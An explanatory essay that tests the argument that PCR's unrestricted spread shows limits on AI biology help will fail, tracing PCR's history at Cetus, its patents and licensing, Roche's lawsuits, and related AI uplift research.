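# The spread of PCR as a precedent for limiting biology help from AI models

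## PCR, AI help with biology, and the argument that links them

The polymerase chain reaction (PCR) is a method for copying a chosen stretch of DNA by repeated heating and cooling. The chemist Kary Mullis conceived it in 1983 at Cetus, a California biotechnology company that later patented it, and he shared the 1993 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. Researchers in nearly every biological field were using PCR by 2006, when Fore, Wiechers and Cook-Deegan reviewed the history of the patents in *The effects of business practices, licensing, and intellectual property*.

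AI developers and governments are now deciding how much to limit the help that AI models give with biology. The same advice that speeds up vaccine research might also help someone trying to make a weapon. One argument against such limits is that PCR, a powerful technique, reached almost every laboratory without anyone vetting its users, and that AI help will spread the same way.

### How PCR works

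DNA has two strands, each a chain of chemical units called nucleotides, which come in four kinds. The units pair in a fixed way across the strands, so the order on one strand determines the order on the other. When the strands are separated, each can serve as the pattern for a new partner.

A PCR tube holds the DNA sample, loose nucleotides, a copying enzyme and two kinds of primer. Primers are short synthetic pieces of DNA that match the two ends of the stretch to be copied. Each cycle begins with heating to about 95 °C, which separates the DNA strands. Cooling then lets a primer attach to its matching site on each strand. At about 72 °C, the enzyme builds a new strand along each old one, starting from the primer. Each double-stranded molecule has now become two, and both are copied in the next cycle. Because the two primers face each other, copying runs inwards from both ends, and after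 a few cycles nearly all the product is the target stretch.

The usual enzyme, Taq polymerase, comes from a hot-spring bacterium and survives the heating step. Heating destroyed the enzyme that Cetus first used, so someone had to add more by hand in every cycle. With Taq, a programmable heating block called a thermal cycler can run the whole process unattended. A run has up to 30 or 40 cycles and takes a few hours, according to NHGRI, the US government's genome research institute.

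The power of the method lies in the repetition. Ruijter and van den Hoff (2025), in *Analysis of qPCR Data*, give the standard formula:

copies after *C* cycles = starting copies × *E*^*C*

Here *E* is the factor by which the number of copies grows in each cycle. It lies between 1 (no copying) and 2 (perfect doubling). Thirty perfect doublings turn a single molecule into 2^30, or about 1.07 billion. Real reactions produce fewer copies. If 90% of the molecules copy successfully in each cycle, *E* is 1.9, and thirty cycles give 1.9^30, or about 230 million. That is less than a quarter of the ideal yield, but three extra cycles more than make up the difference. The growth slows and then stops as the ingredients run low.

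PCR is also very general. With a new pair of primers, the same enzyme and machine can copy a different stretch of DNA, from any organism. Laboratories use PCR to identify people from traces of DNA, detect bacteria and viruses, and diagnose inherited disease.

### Biology uplift

Biology uplift is how much more a person can do in biology with an AI model than without one. The worry about AI models is mainly about uplift in harmful work.

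The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large international group of experts, describes uplift studies as comparisons between people who have a model and people at some relevant baseline, such as internet access alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) uses the internet-only baseline, testing whether a model enables people to do better than they would with the internet alone. This baseline matters for any comparison with published methods, because people in the control group can already read a good deal of the scientific literature. The uplift is whatever the model adds to that.

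In a hypothetical study, 10 out of 100 people complete a task with the internet alone, and 15 out of 100 complete it with the internet and a model. The uplift is five percentage points, or a ratio of 1.5. Both figures apply only to that task, that kind of person and that model. A model might help a student a great deal and a professional virologist not at all, or the reverse. A model's score on a biology exam doesn't measure uplift, because a user may fail to get the relevant information from the model or fail to act on it.

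Zhang and colleagues measured uplift on problems that people could answer at a computer, while Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured it in a laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading language models, and gave them eight weeks to attempt five practical tasks without human guidance. For legal and safety reasons, researchers don't ask participants in either kind of study to build a weapon. They mostly use harmless stand-ins, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and then have to judge how well the results carry over to weapons work.

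### Language models and biological design tools

Two quite different kinds of software can give this help. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, Sandbrink (2023) drew the distinction between them that most later writing follows, and introduced the term "biological design tools" for one of the two kinds.

A general language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, learns from enormous amounts of text, including scientific papers and discussion forums. It can explain a concept, plan a piece of work, or suggest why an experiment went wrong. A biological design tool learns mainly from biological data. *AI for Biologists* (Cai, Kleist and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works for ESM2, a model of proteins. Proteins are chains of amino acids, and the 20 standard amino acids are the model's entire vocabulary. Using millions of known proteins, the model learns to predict hidden amino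 acids from the rest of the chain. The trained model can score how plausible a mutation is, but it cannot explain to a beginner how to hold a pipette. Other tools predict a protein's folded shape, as AlphaFold does, or propose proteins that do not exist in nature.

Sandbrink argued that language models and design tools carry different risks. Language models mostly make existing knowledge easier to reach, so they could increase the number of people able to do harm, while design tools mostly extend what experts can do, so they could increase the amount of harm possible. Together, they might enable more people to cause that greater harm. Sandbrink called these risks largely speculative at the time, and said design tools might one day lower the barrier for beginners too, if their designs came to work without laboratory testing.

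A handful of technology companies produce the leading language models. Biological tools come from many research groups in many countries and are relatively cheap to develop, according to Halstead's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI.

The line between language models and design tools has blurred since 2023. Language models now work as agents, carrying out tasks in several steps and using other software, which can include design tools. Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* that some general models could pick suitable protein design tools and run them, although their planning was inconsistent. A user who could not operate a design tool may now only need to ask for the result. The distinction is still useful because a rule that binds the company behind a language model may not apply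 to the university group that published the design tool.

### Hosted and open-weight models

How a model is distributed matters at least as much as its training data. A hosted model runs on its developer's or a cloud provider's computers, and users send it requests over the internet without ever holding a copy. Because every request passes through the company's machines, the company can refuse it, record it or close the user's account. Several developers already filter requests that bear on weapons.

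An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers set in training that determine what the model produces. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own computers and alter it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) repeats five properties of such models listed by Kapoor and colleagues in 2024: broader access, easier customisation, the ability to run and adapt the model locally, no way to withdraw access, and no way to monitor use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that the websites that distribute models can still take one down, which puts off casual users. Doing so does not remove the copies that people have already made.

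Both general language models and biological design tools can be released openly or kept under the developer's control. ChatGPT runs on its developer's servers, while Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are general language models with open weights. Most leading biological design tools are free to download, but Google DeepMind restricts AlphaProteo, which designs proteins, to selected researchers. A claim about controlling "AI help with biology" may therefore be true of only some of these models.

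### The argument in four steps

The argument from PCR to AI seldom appears in full. Reconstructed, it runs like this:

1. PCR spread to nearly every biology laboratory, and nobody controlled who used it.
2. What held for PCR holds for published biological methods in general.
3. Help from an AI model is like a published method in the respects that matter.
4. So limits on that help will fail, and a limit that fails is not worth its cost.

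Some writers have defended parts of this argument for other technologies. Rob Carlson (2008), in *tracking the spread of biological technologies*, complained that most supporters of regulation had never asked whether it could slow an attacker or whether it would hold back research on countermeasures. In written comments for a 2024 workshop on AI and automated laboratories, Carlson dismissed "the reemergent hallucination that restricting access to DNA synthesis will improve security". That is close to steps 2 and 4, but Carlson was objecting there to controls on DNA synthesis, and does not argue in the comments from PCR to AI models.

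Step 1 makes two historical claims, that PCR spread and that access to it was not controlled, and either could be true without the other. "Control" here means access control, a rule or barrier that determines who may use something. A price is not access control in this sense, because a patent owner who sells to anyone with the money learns nothing about what the buyer intends.

Step 2 draws a general rule from a single case. PCR is among the most successful laboratory methods, and anyone who uses it as the example chose it partly because it spread. The rule also needs to hold for less successful methods, which nobody would have chosen as the example.

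Step 3 applies the rule to AI, and it depends mostly on the phrase "the respects that matter". Once a journal publishes a method, readers can use it and pass it on, and the journal can neither take it back nor find out who is using it. According to Step 3, the source of a model's help loses control of it in the same way. This needs to be checked separately for hosted and open-weight models, because the company behind a hosted model sees each request, while the publisher of an open-weight model may not see any.

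Step 4 combines a forecast with a judgement about downsides, and both depend on the word "fail". A limit might fail in the strict sense that somebody gets round it, or in the broader sense that it makes almost no difference to who can do harm. Strict failure is much easier to establish, but only the broader kind makes the limit worthless. A limit that stops some people and delays others has failed in the strict sense but may still be worth having.

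### What an argument from precedent needs

An argument from precedent uses the outcome of an earlier case as a guide to a later one. It works only if its account of the earlier case is true and the later case shares whatever caused the outcome. Other similarities and differences don't matter. For example, PCR happens in a tube and a language model runs on a computer, but that difference weakens the argument only if the tube was part of the reason PCR went uncontrolled.

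So the cause of PCR's spread has to be found, and there are several possibilities. PCR may have been so useful that people would have obtained it despite any resistance. It may have spread because the recipe was simple and used ordinary laboratory supplies, which would have left no point of control, meaning a supplier or step that users had to go through and that was rare enough to check. The business decisions of the company that owned it may have caused the spread. Or perhaps nobody tried to screen its users because nobody saw a reason to.

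If PCR spread despite serious attempts to restrict it, the precedent bears directly on whether restrictions on AI help would hold. If nobody made a serious attempt, step 1 can be literally true without showing what an attempt would have achieved.

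## How PCR spread from one company to almost every laboratory

Mullis had the idea for PCR in April 1983, and Cetus first published the method in December 1985. About six years later, PCR was a routine tool. Most of the steps in between removed an obstacle that had kept other laboratories from using it.

### Two years inside Cetus

Cetus hired Mullis in 1979 to make oligonucleotides, the short synthetic pieces of DNA that PCR uses as primers. In *The Unusual Origin of the Polymerase Chain Reaction*, Mullis (1990) wrote that machines took over this work and soon made almost more oligonucleotides than the freezer could hold. That left him with plenty of primers and time to experiment.

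In 1984, the Nobel-winning geneticist Joshua Lederberg told Mullis about a conversation he had had some 20 years earlier with Arthur Kornberg, who had discovered DNA polymerase, the kind of enzyme that copies DNA. The two had wondered whether the enzyme could make DNA in large quantities, but never worked out how. Mullis replied that primers had been hard to get then, and that biologists had known hardly any DNA sequences. Even so, he thought all the components had been available for more than 15 years before anyone combined them.

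Mullis's first experiments, in September and October 1983, failed. In December he switched to a simpler target and copied a fragment 25 base pairs long. Few colleagues were interested, and by his own account he had explained the idea to perhaps a hundred people before one of them, Cetus's patent lawyer, agreed that it was significant. The company's managers wanted to sell drugs and diagnostic tests, and saw a general research tool as a distraction. But they gave Mullis a year to work on PCR, and in the summer of 1984 a team of scientists joined him to develop it for diagnostic tests. The team had solid results by November.

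Fore and colleagues attribute most of the delay before publication to the difficulty of getting PCR to work, and little to deliberate secrecy. An academic inventor might still have shared it sooner. Edwin Southern devised a widely used method of detecting DNA in 1973 and, in the two years before he published it, shared it with other scientists by drawing diagrams on scraps of paper.

### The secrecy plan and the decision to publish

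By early 1985 knowledge of PCR was beginning to leak out of Cetus. Its staff were visiting large companies to raise money for diagnostics, and at one presentation a listener's questions showed that they had understood the principle. Tom White, the vice president of research, also heard that Mullis was talking about PCR to outsiders. Cetus decided to file for patents before publishing, because in some countries an earlier publication rules out a patent. It filed the first application on 28 March 1985.

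White remembered Mullis suggesting that Cetus instead sell tubes of ready-mixed reagents without revealing what was in them. Customers would add their DNA and be amazed at how much came out. Mullis later said he had only mentioned this casually.

Fore and colleagues give two reasons the plan would have failed. Customers could have analysed the mixture and made it themselves. Cetus had also applied for patents abroad, where patent offices publish applications after 18 months. The method would therefore have become public in about September 1986, unless Cetus abandoned those applications and the rights that went with them.

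A sealed tube could copy only the target that Cetus had picked primers for, so a customer with a different target would have had to order a new tube or find out what primers were for. A secret mixture might have worked for a single diagnostic test, at least for a while, but researchers could hardly have used it as a general tool. The plan also would not have restricted who could use PCR, since Cetus would have sold the tubes to anyone who paid.

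Cetus chose to publish PCR and planned two papers, one by Mullis on the principle and one by the team on diagnosing sickle-cell anaemia. The team finished first, and *Science* printed its paper on 20 December 1985. *Nature* and *Science* both rejected Mullis's paper, which did not appear until 1987.

People disagree about how much the 1985 paper revealed about PCR. Mullis complained that by the end of the editing it was almost two-thirds about PCR and contained everything a reader needed to know. National Geographic said in 2021 that the paper only hinted at PCR's power as a technique in its own right. Both could be right, because a careful reader could find the method in the paper, but a biologist with no interest in sickle-cell anaemia had little reason to read it.

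In May 1986, Mullis presented PCR at a symposium on human molecular biology at Cold Spring Harbor. He recalled that the audience saw at once that they could use it. Cetus began receiving inquiries about the "PCR thing", according to its patent lawyer, and the managers who had thought PCR a distraction reconsidered it.

### Taq, machines and kits

Anyone could now try PCR, but it was tedious. The Scientist's *A Not-So-Simple Idea*, which draws on the memories of the Cetus geneticist Henry Erlich, describes researchers moving tubes by hand between water baths at different temperatures. Researchers who added enzyme by hand had to do so about thirty times per tube in a thirty-cycle run.

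Cetus's engineers started with the water baths. In 1985 they built a machine, "Mr. Cycle", that changed the temperature automatically. A person still had to stand by and add enzyme, according to The Scientist's *The History and Evolution of PCR*.

The Cetus team tested several heat-loving bacteria, settled on *Thermus aquaticus*, and purified its enzyme, Taq polymerase, in three weeks of overtime. According to *DNA polymerases as useful reagents for biotechnology*, a 2014 review, a student had already described the enzyme in work for a master's degree, and nobody had foreseen how famous it would become. Taq let researchers run the copying step hotter, which makes primers less likely to attach to the wrong piece of DNA.

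Cetus did not want to become an instrument company, so in December 1985 it formed a joint venture with the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer. The venture began selling a thermal cycler and a reagent kit in November 1987. Mullis had spent months making educated guesses about the solutions, concentrations, temperatures and timing for the first PCR experiments. A laboratory that bought the kit got the results of that work along with the ingredients.

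Laboratories could always get a machine without buying one from the venture. The Science Museum Group's *Polymerase Chain Reaction Machine for amplifying DNA, Cambridge, England, 1988* describes a prototype that two scientists in Cambridge developed through a company called Cambio. Berkeley Lab's *New apparatus doubles speed of DNA replication* describes how engineers at a US national laboratory in California built their own cyclers from water tanks and computer-controlled valves. A thermal cycler only has to change temperature accurately on a schedule, so plenty of engineers could make one.

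The venture's sales rose from $4 million in 1987 to more than $26 million in 1989. The 1987 figure makes the growth look steeper than it was, because the kit and the cycler were on sale for only the last weeks of that year. The number of publications also grew quickly. Fildes's *Cetus And PCR*, a letter from Cetus in June 1989, reported nearly 400 papers citing PCR tests. Cetus had a motive to stress this number, because it was answering a complaint that its licensing was holding back research, but other counts are consistent with it. In April 1990 Mullis wrote of more than 1,000 published reports, and in 1991 alone over a thousand papers cited at least one of the original PCR publications.

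### The citation comparison

Fore and colleagues tried to find out whether the patents slowed PCR's spread by comparing it with two unpatented tools. These were pBR322, a small ring of DNA that biologists use to carry genes into bacteria, and Maxam-Gilbert sequencing, an early method of reading DNA. For all three tools, they counted the papers that cited the original description in each year after its publication, then calculated the correlation between PCR's yearly counts and those of each other tool. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall in perfect proportion, and a correlation of 0 means they have no straight-line relationship.

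The correlation was 0.84 with Maxam-Gilbert sequencing and 0.91 with pBR322. Fore and colleagues took these correlations as a sign that patents had not severely hampered the spread of PCR, but called their work "far from conclusive".

Citations to most successful papers follow a similar curve. In *Attention decay in science* (2015), Parolo, Pan and colleagues found that yearly citations to papers in several fields typically rise, peak within two to seven years, and then fall. The citation counts of any two methods that follow this pattern will be strongly correlated, whether or not one of them is patented. PCR's citations peaked in 1991, six years after the *Science* paper, within the usual range.

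A high correlation was always likely, but it was not guaranteed. *Scientometric engineering* (2021), a study of preprints, left the most cited 1% out of its analysis because their citations no longer followed the regular pattern. PCR and the two comparison tools are all famous enough that one of them might also have departed from it.

A correlation also doesn't depend on scale. If patents had halved the number of PCR papers every year, the curve would have the same shape at half the height, and the correlations would still be 0.84 and 0.91. The test could detect a patent that changed the timing of PCR's spread, but not one that cut its use by a constant proportion.

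Fore and colleagues themselves point out that researchers who used unlicensed supplies may have avoided citing the PCR papers, and that no comparison of this kind can show what would have happened without a patent. Their second piece of evidence is that citations fell in 1992, even though the drug company Roche had bought the PCR rights in December 1991 and eased the licence terms the next month. If the old terms had been holding many researchers back, citations ought to have risen. However, a decline was due around 1992 anyway. Scientists also stop citing a method once everybody knows it, so use of PCR could easily have been growing while citations fell.

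PCR still spread widely. Fore and colleagues wrote that by 2006 it would have been hard to find a molecular biology laboratory anywhere that did not use it regularly. But we cannot tell from the citations whether PCR spread as fast or as far as it would have without patents.

### Cheap machines and locally made enzyme

The first core US patent expired on 28 March 2005. One person in the industry expected most companies to be able to cut the price of a unit of reagent from 18–20 cents to 3 or 4 cents. Tom White, by then at another company, thought the expiry made little difference because most people were already using newer versions of PCR. He was probably right about well-funded laboratories, but the later fall in prices mattered more to schools, hobbyists and laboratories in poorer countries.

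OpenPCR's *DNA is now DIY* (2011) announced a PCR machine kit that buyers could assemble with a set of screwdrivers, and gave the price of a traditional machine as around $3,000. Chai no longer makes the original OpenPCR, but the parts list and designs are still public. A team in Kathmandu drew on the concept for its own machine, Pagoda PCR, which uses an ordinary computer fan for cooling (Waiba, Bhattarai and colleagues, *Low-cost Polymerase Chain Reaction (PCR) technology for the detection of DNA amplicons*, 2023).

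Other designers made even cheaper machines. Wong, Wong and colleagues went back to water baths and built theirs from off-the-shelf items (*A Rapid and Low-Cost PCR Thermal Cycler for Low Resource Settings*, 2015). In announcing *PocketPCR*, its maker offered kits for a machine that runs from a USB port. Luo, Cheng and colleagues built one that can complete two 30-cycle runs on one charge of a power bank (*A portable low-cost polymerase chain reaction device*, 2025). It copied kelp genes with results comparable to those from commercial instruments.

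| Machine | Price | What the price covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPCR, 2011 | $512 | Kit for 16 tubes | OpenPCR |
| Water-bath cycler, 2015 | $130 | Parts | Wong and colleagues |
| PocketPCR, 2020 | €99 | Kit | *PocketPCR* |
| Four-tube portable machine, 2025 | About $120 | Parts | Luo and colleagues |

The prices for parts don't include the builder's time, and a finished machine costs more. Ward's Science's *miniPCR® miniX Thermal Cyclers* lists an eight-tube model with a three-year warranty at $851.89. Used machines can cost less than new parts. A dealer's page, Life Sciences Trading's *Perkin Elmer Cetus 480 DNA Thermal Cycler*, lists one with the original venture's name on it at $166.25.

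Laboratories can also make the enzyme themselves. In *Data of self-made Taq DNA polymerase prepared for screening purposes*, Konovalova, Schulga and colleagues (2017) reported that their laboratory routinely used Taq it had made in a few hours without expensive equipment. The Kenyan research institute KEMRI was developing its own Taq product by 2010, according to *Turning science into health solutions*.

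Homemade ingredients can save a lot of money. *Open educational resources for distributed hands-on teaching in molecular biology*, a 2025 paper, reports costs from Chile for LAMP, a relative of PCR that copies DNA at a constant temperature. Each reaction cost $0.36 with homemade ingredients, compared with $3.38 to $3.86 with imported commercial enzymes.

Homemade enzyme isn't always as good as commercial enzyme. In a 2026 test for an antibiotic-resistance gene, *Thermal optimized PCR coupled to CRISPR-Cas12a for rapid detection* found that a PCR assay was over 600 times less sensitive with in-house Taq than with a commercial enzyme. In-house enzyme might still be worth having when supplies fail, as they did during the COVID-19 pandemic, when research groups in several countries responded by learning to make their own reagents. Bird, Linnes and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in reagent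 manufacturing to support the global diagnostics supply chain*, found local production technically feasible, but warned that the successes so far don't prove it can be sustained at scale.

A person with a home-built cycler and homemade Taq would still usually have to order primers from a company that makes synthetic DNA. A reader commenting on Hackaday's *Put the power of PCR in your pocket* (2020) complained that getting them was very complicated, with slow delivery and legal obstacles, though that is only one hobbyist's experience.

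### The conditions for spread

PCR spread mostly because Cetus published it, the method was easy to describe, its components were common, nearly every biologist had a use for it, and its owner promoted it.

PCR probably spread at first mainly because it was useful. Before PCR, a biologist who wanted many copies of a human gene usually had to insert it into a ring of DNA and grow the copies in bacteria. Mullis considered this much too slow for routine analysis. PCR could make the copies in an afternoon from a sample as small as a single hair, which made it worthwhile even though it took a lot of tedious work with water baths.

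PCR spread easily between laboratories because the method was simple and its ingredients were ordinary. In Mullis's words, it needed only "a test tube, a few simple reagents and a source of heat". Getting clean results took more skill than this suggests, but the supplies were common. Biologists already used polymerases, primers and nucleotides to read DNA sequences, so a supplier in 1986 could not have identified the people doing PCR from orders for these ingredients alone.

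Cetus did, however, choose to publish and promote PCR. Its scientists collaborated with university researchers and helped them become proficient, according to Fildes, and in November 1988 it announced a division devoted to PCR. The joint venture had machines and reagents to sell, so Cetus stood to gain from every new user. If Cetus had kept quiet, PCR would probably still have spread, because word was already getting out and the ingredients were widely available. It would probably have spread later, but nobody knows how much later. Fore and colleagues describe the arguments inside Cetus as being about money, patents and scientific credit, and they record no discussion of keeping PCR away from people who might misuse it.

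## Patents and licences: the controls PCR did have

PCR had an owner who could legally refuse to let people use it. A US patent lets its holder stop others from making, using or selling an invention, and the holder doesn't have to license anyone. Cetus received the basic PCR patents in 1987, and until they began to expire in 2005, anyone in the US who ran PCR without a licence risked infringing them.

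Cetus, and later Roche, used this power to make money. Their licences sorted users by purpose, such as research or medical testing, but only because some uses were worth more. None of the terms that Fore and colleagues describe depended on whether a customer could be trusted. So although PCR was not free for anyone to use, the claim that nobody vetted its users holds up.

### What Cetus asked for

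Cetus licensed other companies to develop diagnostic tests, sold machines and reagents to researchers through its joint venture with Perkin-Elmer, and kept forensic work for itself.

It also charged non-profit and academic laboratories an up-front fee of $15,000, according to Fore and colleagues. It is unclear how many had to pay. The National Research Council's *Intellectual Property Rights and Research Tools in Molecular Biology* (1997), a summary of a 1996 workshop, traces the practice of including the right to use PCR in product prices back to Cetus. A laboratory that bought everything from the joint venture may not have needed a separate licence.

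Scientists were angrier about a plan for "reach-through" royalties, under which Cetus would have taken a share of the income from anything that users created with PCR. If a university group used PCR to find a gene and a company later sold a drug based on it, Cetus would have had a claim on the sales, though it had contributed only the copying method. *Business Week* compared this to a software company demanding royalties from a best-selling author who had used its word processor.

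*The Scientist* reported months of "confusion, doubt, and outrage" before Cetus clarified its position (Dalton, in *Cetus Modifies Rigid Stance On DNA Method*). The article drew the 1989 letter in which Fildes denied that Cetus had interfered with "freedom of scientific thought". Ellen Daniell, Roche's director of licensing, told the 1996 workshop that the dismay still affected how scientists saw Roche's own policy.

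The dispute over PCR licensing was about how much researchers had to pay. According to the National Research Council, almost no one questioned whether a company should be able to patent such an important tool or charge researchers for using it.

Cetus also had to defend the patents themselves. In August 1989 the chemical company DuPont sued, arguing that scientists had already described the process in the 1970s. The US patent office re-examined both basic patents and upheld them a year later, and in February 1991 a jury unanimously upheld them too. If DuPont had won, Cetus would have lost its legal control over the basic process, whatever it had written into its licences.

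### Roche makes the purchase the licence

Roche's new terms of January 1992 dropped the $15,000 fee and cut the royalty on PCR-based products and tests to as little as 9%. For ordinary research, a laboratory now covered the up-front part of the licence by buying a thermal cycler from an authorised dealer, and the continuing part by using licensed reagents. Researchers had nothing to negotiate because the prices of these products already included the royalty.

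This made it easy to collect money from thousands of laboratories, but anyone who could buy the machine and the reagents had the licence.

Roche did sometimes forbid whole categories of use. It refused to grant rights for paternity testing and the diagnosis of infectious diseases until its 1992 terms opened up both fields. Fore and colleagues present these as commercial decisions, not safety ones.

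Companies paid much more than academic researchers. The prices below come from different years and cover different rights, but they show the rough range.

| Licence | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Non-profit and academic laboratories, under Cetus | $15,000 up front | Fore and colleagues |
| Taq for uses other than PCR, sold by Promega from 1990 | $30,000 up front and 10% of sales | Fore and colleagues |
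| Diagnostic testing by a non-profit institution, under Roche | Royalty of 9% or 12% | National Research Council |
| PCR-based products in certain fields outside diagnostics, under Roche | $100,000–$500,000 up front and a 15% royalty | National Research Council |
| Recombinant DNA, an earlier method patented by two universities | About $10,000 a year and a royalty of 0.5–10% | National Research Council |

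The charges did stop some work. Several people at the 1996 workshop said they could not afford many experiments because of the price of Taq, and one cancer specialist, Bernard Poiesz, said licence fees had made sensitive HIV tests too expensive for widespread use. Yet Poiesz knew of no company that had done better at making its technology available for research. Tom Caskey, a past president of the Human Genome Organization, thought Roche had "behaved fantastically" towards researchers. Human geneticists had more money than most biologists, which probably explains some of the disagreement.

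Even so, nearly every molecular biology laboratory ended up using PCR. The charges may well have reduced the number of experiments without doing much to reduce the number of laboratories that could perform them. They prevented work that people could not afford, and whether people could afford an experiment has little to do with whether it was dangerous.

### Why Roche sued suppliers

Many laboratories avoided the charges by buying unlicensed supplies. Roche tried to keep track of them, but it took the suppliers to court.

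The first was Promega, which sold enzymes to laboratories. In 1990, Cetus had licensed it to sell Taq for any purpose except PCR. Promega turned down a licence that included PCR, which would have cost five times as much, saying that there was enough demand for Taq for other uses. The agreement barred Promega from promoting its enzyme for PCR or helping customers use it for PCR.

Promega's Taq cost about half as much as the licensed version, and many customers bought it for PCR anyway. By one contemporary estimate, these customers accounted for up to 85% of Promega's Taq sales.

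This was the closest PCR came to a rule about what buyers could do with an ingredient, and a great many of them ignored it. The rule was weak because Promega made money on every sale, so it had no reason to question buyers, and scientists who used the cheaper enzyme had no sense of doing harm. The episode is good evidence that a restriction on use fails when it depends on the buyer's promise and the seller gains by not checking. It is much weaker evidence about a restriction that the seller has a reason to enforce.

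Roche sued Promega on 27 October 1992 and sought more than $30 million. Promega had only sold the enzyme, so the court wanted to know who had infringed the PCR patents. In May 1995 Roche handed over a list of more than 200 people, including researchers at Harvard, Stanford, MIT and the National Cancer Institute. Roche had found them by reading their published papers, which normally name the supplier of each material.

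Roche said it would not sue anyone on the list, and it never did. "We're suing the inducer," its lawyer explained, meaning Promega, the company that had led others to infringe. There were also practical reasons not to sue the scientists. A patent suit can cost millions of dollars, while the lost royalties from one university laboratory would be small. Suing scientists would also have been terrible publicity, and Roche wanted them as customers. The single case against Promega, by contrast, covered more than 50 million units of enzyme sold in three years.

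In December 1999 Judge Vaughn Walker ruled against Roche in the Promega case. He found that Cetus had misled the patent office on eight occasions to get its patent on natural Taq, including by withholding data and implying that it had run comparisons it had not run. That made the patent unenforceable. An appeals court later threw out two of the eight findings and asked Walker to reconsider, but he reached the same result in 2004. The patents on the PCR process itself survived, and Roche and Promega were still fighting over those in 2006.

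Roche did better against MJ Research, a maker of thermal cyclers. It sued in June 1998 together with Applera, the parent of the instrument maker Applied Biosystems, after four years of licence talks had failed. MJ argued that its machines had other uses and that it didn't know what customers did with them. The plaintiffs produced a survey in which 96% of the researchers who had bought MJ's cyclers used them for PCR. They also presented pictures of MJ's website from before the trial, which described the machines as adapted for PCR, and there was testimony that MJ had given away PCR kits with the machines.

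In April 2004 the jury awarded $19.8 million and found that MJ had infringed some of the patents deliberately. In March 2005 the judge doubled the damages for those patents, which raised the total to $35.4 million. MJ's founders, the brothers John and Michael Finney, each had to pay 5% of the total personally, or about $1.8 million.

The MJ case shows that a maker of thermal cyclers would almost certainly know that its customers were doing PCR, while a supplier of ordinary DNA reagents might not. Suppliers could therefore have been held responsible for how customers used their products, at least where one use dominated the market, but the courts held them responsible only for unpaid royalties.

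### How scientists reacted to the list

Legal scholars have mostly assumed that university scientists ignore patents. One survey of 507 researchers found that only 1% of the academics had delayed a project because of a patent, and none had abandoned one. Many believed that the law exempted research that wasn't for profit. A US appeals court largely ended that belief in 2002, in *Madey v. Duke University*, but the Promega case came earlier.

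A legal scholar later used Roche's list to test the assumption. The scholar searched the full text of journal papers published between 1990 and 2010 for the names of Roche's and Promega's Taq products, counting Perkin-Elmer's with Roche's because Perkin-Elmer sold the enzyme under licence. The search found 3,331 papers for Roche and 3,327 for Promega, which the scholar sorted by the first author's country and by whether that author worked at a university or a private organisation.

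US university scientists' mentions of Roche's and Promega's enzymes rose roughly together until 1995. After Roche named its 200 researchers, mentions of its enzyme climbed steeply, while mentions of Promega's rose much more slowly. After the ruling of December 1999, mentions of Roche's enzyme dropped sharply, while mentions of Promega's continued to rise.

Two comparisons make it more likely that the legal threat was the cause:

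- **Companies.** Company scientists publish relatively few papers, so the scholar counted mentions in US patents instead. Companies turned towards Roche's enzyme in 1992, when Roche sued Promega, and showed no similar increase after 1995. Universities did the opposite. Each group seems to have reacted when it first felt threatened.
- **Other countries.** In countries where Roche had no patent on Taq, university scientists' mentions of the two products followed very similar paths throughout. If Roche had simply improved its enzyme or its marketing, its share should probably have risen there as well.

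The main weakness is that the counts measure what scientists wrote, which may not be what they bought. Roche had found its 200 names by reading methods sections, so a scientist who wanted to stay off the next list could stop mentioning Promega. The scholar acknowledges this, along with the possibility that some scientists named the wrong brand. But omissions would only lower the count for Promega and would not explain the rise in Roche's. Unless many scientists were lying about their enzyme, some must have switched.

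The reversal after 1999 is harder to interpret. Papers take months to write and publish, so many of those that appeared in 2000 must have described experiments done before the ruling. A sharp and immediate fall therefore seems too fast to be due entirely to new purchases. The ruling also changed less than the headlines suggested, because it did not affect the PCR process patents, and Roche said that 90% of the Taq on sale was a genetically engineered form covered by other patents. If scientists did go back to Promega because of the ruling, they were responding more to the news than to any change in their legal position.

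The 1995 result is still striking because Roche had promised not to sue these scientists, and many of them thought it couldn't. Publishing a list of names was apparently enough to make a good number of them switch to an enzyme that cost about twice as much. But they only changed their supplier. They could carry on doing PCR with the licensed enzyme, and Roche wanted them to.

### Could a licence have enforced safety?

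Roche could in principle have used its PCR patents to promote safety, because the owner of a patented method can make safety a condition of the licence. Nobody seems to have proposed this for PCR, but Stanford University did propose it for recombinant DNA, the technique of joining DNA from different organisms and growing the result in cells such as bacteria.

Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California developed the recombinant DNA technique in the early 1970s. Other scientists feared it might accidentally produce dangerous microbes. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, issued safety guidelines for the research it funded. The guidelines did not bind private companies. Stanford had applied for a patent on the technique in November 1974, and licences seemed to offer a way to require companies to follow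 the guidelines.

Stanford's managers at first made only modest claims for patents as a safeguard. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, quotes an August 1974 letter to NIH from Niels Reimers, the university's licensing manager. Reimers promised to take great care to prevent misuse, but conceded that the main safeguard was the responsible conduct of scientists, not patent rights. Cohen went further in June 1976, when he told scientists who criticised the patent at an MIT symposium that Stanford intended to make industrial licensees follow the NIH guidelines. He was defending himself, and Yi treats the safety argument partly as a justification for a patent that many colleagues disliked.

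NIH asked scientists, companies and other government agencies about the idea, and reported their answers in *The Patenting of Recombinant DNA Research Inventions Developed Under DHEW Support* (1977). Most of the companies had reservations about a compulsory condition but could accept one if NIH adapted the guidelines for industry. Several respondents thought it could only be a stopgap until Congress passed a law. One pointed out that universities had no means of monitoring their licensees, so the government would have to do it. Another thought the universities should enforce the condition, since patent holders did the enforcing in every other field.

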